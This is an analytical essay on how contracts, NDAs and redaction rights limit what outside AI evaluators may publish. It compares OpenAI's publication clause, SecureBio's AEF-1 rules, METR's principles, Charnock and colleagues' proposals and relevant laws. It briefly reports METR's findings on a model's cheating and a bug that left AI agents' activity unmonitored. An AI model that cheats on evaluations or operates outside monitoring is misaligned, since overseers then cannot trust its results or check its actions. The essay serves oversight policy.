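The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and Illinois's SB 315 both require developers to involve outsiders. Developers can choose to sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while SB 315 is a state law on large frontier developers. Charnock and colleagues quote the relevant provisions of both.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires companies that sign to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures meant to reduce them. They must also hire a third party each year to carry out "an independent audit of compliance" with that part of the law. The audits start in 2028, according to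 the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The quoted provisions place duties only on the developer, which must have its models tested, describe its approach and hire an auditor. They do not give the evaluator a right to publish, and they do not mention NDAs. If OpenAI hired the biosecurity firm to satisfy the Code, and the firm found the 15% failure rate, OpenAI would have had the model tested, as Appendix 3.5 requires. But unless a separate rule on publication or confidentiality applied, the firm would still need to check its own contract to find out whether it could tell anyone.

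The Illinois audit also differs from a safety test because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including any duties tied to its published framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass, and the auditor might have no reason to examine how often the model helps someone who asks about viruses.

The Researcher clause's exception for disclosures "required by law" would apply if a statute obliged the evaluator to file its own report of a dangerous finding with a regulator. The exception would not help the evaluator if the statute placed that duty only on OpenAI. Legislators who wanted to limit NDAs could therefore place a reporting duty directly on evaluators or make certain secrecy terms unenforceable.

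A developer that has to describe its use of third parties publicly could also state whether it keeps a veto over evaluators' reports. The quoted wording does not require this, but a regulator or journalist could reasonably ask.

Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a political pledge, promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That promise does not commit the companies to letting evaluators publish their findings. Anthropic went further by announcing that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

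OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, on 16 November 2026 and said that this met its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that claim plausible and praised the choice of assessors. But he argued that the agreements fell short of an earlier, stronger pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

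### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules

Little law covers what an evaluator may publish, but evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, recommends the AEF-1 standard as an example of the terms that credible evaluations need. SecureBio, a forum member, helped develop the standard, and METR's *Careers* page lists it among those METR has contributed to.

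SecureBio has published an account of how it applies AEF-1 in every assessment. It groups its practices under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. Three of these relate directly to secrecy.

SecureBio decides how to run the assessment and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. It shows each report to the developer before publication so that the developer can point out confidential business information, which SecureBio can then redact.

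A developer has no authority to redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It withholds biological information that could help someone do harm. To identify such information, it uses a reference set of material that AI models should refuse to provide, consults experts in universities, civil society and government, or does both.

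SecureBio discloses which tests it ran, which versions of the model it had access to and for how long, and any funding for the assessment. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in the public report. Under the Supplier clause, the length of access and the fee might both be secret terms of the agreement.

The ban on hiding poor results also limits what a developer can remove by claiming ownership. SecureBio also redacts "protected intellectual property", and OpenAI presumably owns the evaluator's work product under at least some of its agreements. Without the ban, OpenAI could argue that the 15% failure rate was its own intellectual property and ask SecureBio to remove it. The ban defeats that argument if the real purpose is to hide a bad score. But purpose can be hard to prove, because a developer can usually point to some technical detail in a paragraph it wants removed. The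 evaluator then has to work out whether the developer is objecting to the detail or to the finding.

SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It has done this for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Independent publication matters most when a system card gives a single score without specifying the model version, as the GPT-5.6 card did with SecureBio's virology result. SecureBio also promises to publish corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind, which would be difficult if each correction needed the developer's written approval.

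SecureBio's rules conflict with OpenAI's publications clause, which requires written approval of the whole text. Yet SecureBio tests OpenAI's models and says it always follows its rules. It probably either negotiated a contract that gives it more freedom, or signed something like the printed clause and relied on OpenAI not to use its full power. In the second case, SecureBio's rules would not bind OpenAI. An evaluator's policy limits a developer only if the contract repeats it or the evaluator is willing to turn down the work.

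AEF-1 also seems to allow quite different arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum's early examples of adoption include METR's Frontier Risk Report, SecureBio's rules and an evaluation by Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems. The companies in METR's report could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than SecureBio allows. Readers of a report that follows AEF-1 therefore still need to check what the developer could remove.

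### METR's principles for working with companies

In November 2026, METR used its right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions. That right reflects a general approach to risk assessment that METR set out in a statement dated 14 October. Under this approach, evaluators accept that the developer will redact and focus on making the effect of the redactions visible.

The approach seems to have taken time to reach METR's contracts. On 20 October, six days after the statement, METR published another review of Anthropic under terms that still gave Anthropic a veto. The most likely reason is that the two sides had agreed those terms earlier. An evaluator that announces a new principle still has to wait for each existing agreement to expire or persuade the developer to change it.

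METR supports its position with funding rules. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It also promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. An evaluator with independent donors can afford to turn down a contract that includes a veto, whereas a firm that depends on fees may have to accept it.

### Proposals for evaluators inside the company

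Standards such as AEF-1 developed around tests of finished models. In September 2026 the heads of several developers said they would let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with this access see far more, so developers have more reason to want secrecy, though the public also has more reason to want a report.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter within days. The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and people who run or work for evaluators. They ask developers to limit the scope of NDAs and to let evaluators describe their access and the broader terms of the engagement. The letter would allow a "time-limited redaction process" to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public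 safety.

The time limit applies to the process, so a developer could not hold up a report indefinitely by refusing to finish reading it, a delay that OpenAI's printed clause allows. The limit does not require redacted passages to be published later. Intellectual property is the weak point in the list, because OpenAI cited it when limiting METR to thirty quotations from its agents' reasoning. The word "critical" should exclude trivial claims, but the letter does not name anyone to decide what is critical.

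The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to a company's board. Developers should also encourage them to report disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. Such disagreements are easy to lose in an agreed text, and readers can learn more from them than from the compromise wording.

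Charnock and colleagues turn similar aims into contract terms and describe four levels of public disclosure. The table applies these levels to the biosecurity firm's test, although the paper is mainly about evaluators who study a company's internal systems.

| Level | What the public would learn about the firm's test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that it took place | The developer faces no public pressure to fix a problem |
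| A statement that the review occurred | That the firm tested OpenAI's model from 1 to 21 March, and why | Readers may take the test itself as a sign that the model is safe |
| A summary report | That the firm thought the safeguards too weak, what access it had, the main uncertainties and what it recommended | Readers cannot check the evidence |
| A detailed report | All of that, plus the methods, the evidence, the open questions and any terms that limited the firm | It takes more work to prepare and could expose secrets or weaknesses |

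The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material. The developer would publish a reply stating which recommendations it accepted, how it would carry them out, and why it rejected the others.

The redaction categories are similar to those proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. However, an unfavourable finding is often commercially sensitive too. OpenAI, for example, might lose customers if a 15% failure rate became public. The rule works only if the contract defines "commercially sensitive" as information a competitor could use.

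| Terms | What the developer could remove | Limit on the developer's time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's publications clause | Anything, because it must approve the text | None in the printed text |
| SecureBio's rules | Confidential business information, but not poor results | None stated |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Material that would harm critical interests in the five areas | Yes, but of no stated length |
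| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Sensitive information in defined categories, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Yes, but of no stated length |

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an "exit clause", which would let a developer block release of the findings but require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the engagement. In METR's pilot study, by contrast, a company could withdraw without anyone knowing that it had taken part. With an exit clause, readers would see that a review had happened and that no findings followed. Many would suspect that the findings were bad, which would discourage developers from using the clause lightly. Charnock and colleagues say the option might attract reluctant companies, but warn that it would let a developer keep adverse findings from the public, and they do not include it in their recommendations.

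Other proposed terms protect evaluators from lawsuits and retaliation. A "safe harbor" would commit the developer not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without it, an evaluator who tests a monitoring system by trying to get past it could look much like an intruder. The agreement would also preserve any whistleblowing rights evaluators have by law, make exceptions to confidentiality for whistleblowing, and forbid retaliation by the developer or the evaluator's employer.

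The last proposal would fill a gap in the American trade-secret immunity, which protects people who report a suspected violation of law. Charnock and colleagues want individuals to be able to tell the relevant authorities about "serious safety risks or wrongdoing" if they reasonably believe what they report. One of the firm's virologists could then report that the model helps people make dangerous viruses even if she did not think anyone had broken the law, though she still could not go to a newspaper. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such rights may expose developers to more liability, and that the matters they cover would be hard to define.

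Evaluation organisations would have their own route for serious concerns, first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If those routes failed, they could send a government body a largely unredacted report. The contract would define in advance what counts as serious enough and which body would receive the report. The firm would then not have to wait for a legal demand before telling officials anything confidential, as it does under the Researcher clause. METR's public account of its pilot with Anthropic describes no formal procedure of this kind. Anthropic fixed one serious bug within a day of METR's finding it, but the account does not describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused.

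Some of the security measures in the paper could make it harder to publish findings. They include company-owned laptops, limits on taking copies away, and rules on storing, reviewing and deleting the evaluator's notes. These precautions are sensible when someone has access to a company's most valuable systems, but if all the notes are on the developer's machines, an evaluator may lose the evidence for a disputed finding when the engagement ends. The paper says that too much control over notes could undermine the evaluator's independence, and mentions escrow, in which a third party holds the notes for both sides.

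Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators publicly verify or falsify them. This could reduce the conflict over secrecy, because an evaluator can report that a claim is false without publishing all the evidence. For example, if OpenAI claimed that its filter stopped at least 95% of disguised requests for help with viruses, an evaluator could report that the claim was false and keep its test transcripts private.

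Apollo Research's design depends on developers making precise claims, and Cotra argues for publishing the evidence partly because she thinks they rarely do. A public verdict on a vague claim would reassure people without informing them. Her argument is convincing for questions about a model's hidden intentions, but a verdict on a failure rate in a defined test would be fairly informative even without the transcripts.

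### Whether stricter terms would reduce access

Nearly all of this access is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a contract can choose another evaluator or none. Charnock and colleagues concede repeatedly that their terms might make companies less willing to take part. They expect companies to be reluctant to accept detailed reports and unannounced inspections, and most reluctant to accept reports to government, which they think may be difficult to arrange while participation is voluntary.

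Losing access would be harmful because testing can be useful even if the public never hears about it. If the biosecurity firm insisted on an unconditional right to publish and OpenAI denied it access, OpenAI might never learn that its filter failed 15% of the time. The bug that Anthropic fixed within a day had left some of its AI agents' activity unmonitored, and fixing it made users and bystanders safer whether or not they read about it.

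Recent cases give little reason to fear that developers will reject stricter terms. Four developers joined METR's pilot study with no right to block the report. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reviews in the same autumn that it expanded METR's access. OpenAI included METR among its four assessors in November, a few months after METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and its report on the Hugging Face attack.

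This evidence has limits. The developers made these concessions after a run of public incidents, when refusing outside scrutiny would have looked bad, and they may concede less in a quieter year. METR is also hard to replace, whereas a little-known firm that asked for the same terms might lose the contract to a competitor that asked for less. Anthropic's heavy redactions in November show that a developer could also accept better terms on paper and then make full use of the rights it still has.

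A shared standard reduces the second problem. If every credible evaluator refuses to let developers hide poor results, a developer can't avoid that rule by changing evaluators. AEF-1 could have this effect, but only if enough evaluators adopt it and readers learn to distrust reports that don't follow it. Government institutes would also have to refuse, or a developer could cite a government test instead of a private one.

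A law that requires outside testing prevents developers from going without an evaluator. The quoted parts of the EU Code and SB 315 do this to some extent, but a developer can still look for the evaluator whose NDA favors it most. Compulsory testing would then lead to more tests but not necessarily more public findings. To prevent this, a legislature or regulator would have to set minimum publication terms as well as require testing.

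The terms for voluntary tests could depend on how the developer uses the result. A company that commissions a private test to find its own mistakes has a fair claim to secrecy, except about serious dangers that the authorities need to know about. That claim is much weaker once it tells customers or regulators that outsiders have tested the model. An evaluator could ask for a clause that lets it publish its main conclusions, and any limits on its access, whenever the developer publicly cites its work. This would be less demanding for a reluctant developer than an unconditional right to publish, and it would stop the developer from using the evaluator's name while hiding the 15%.
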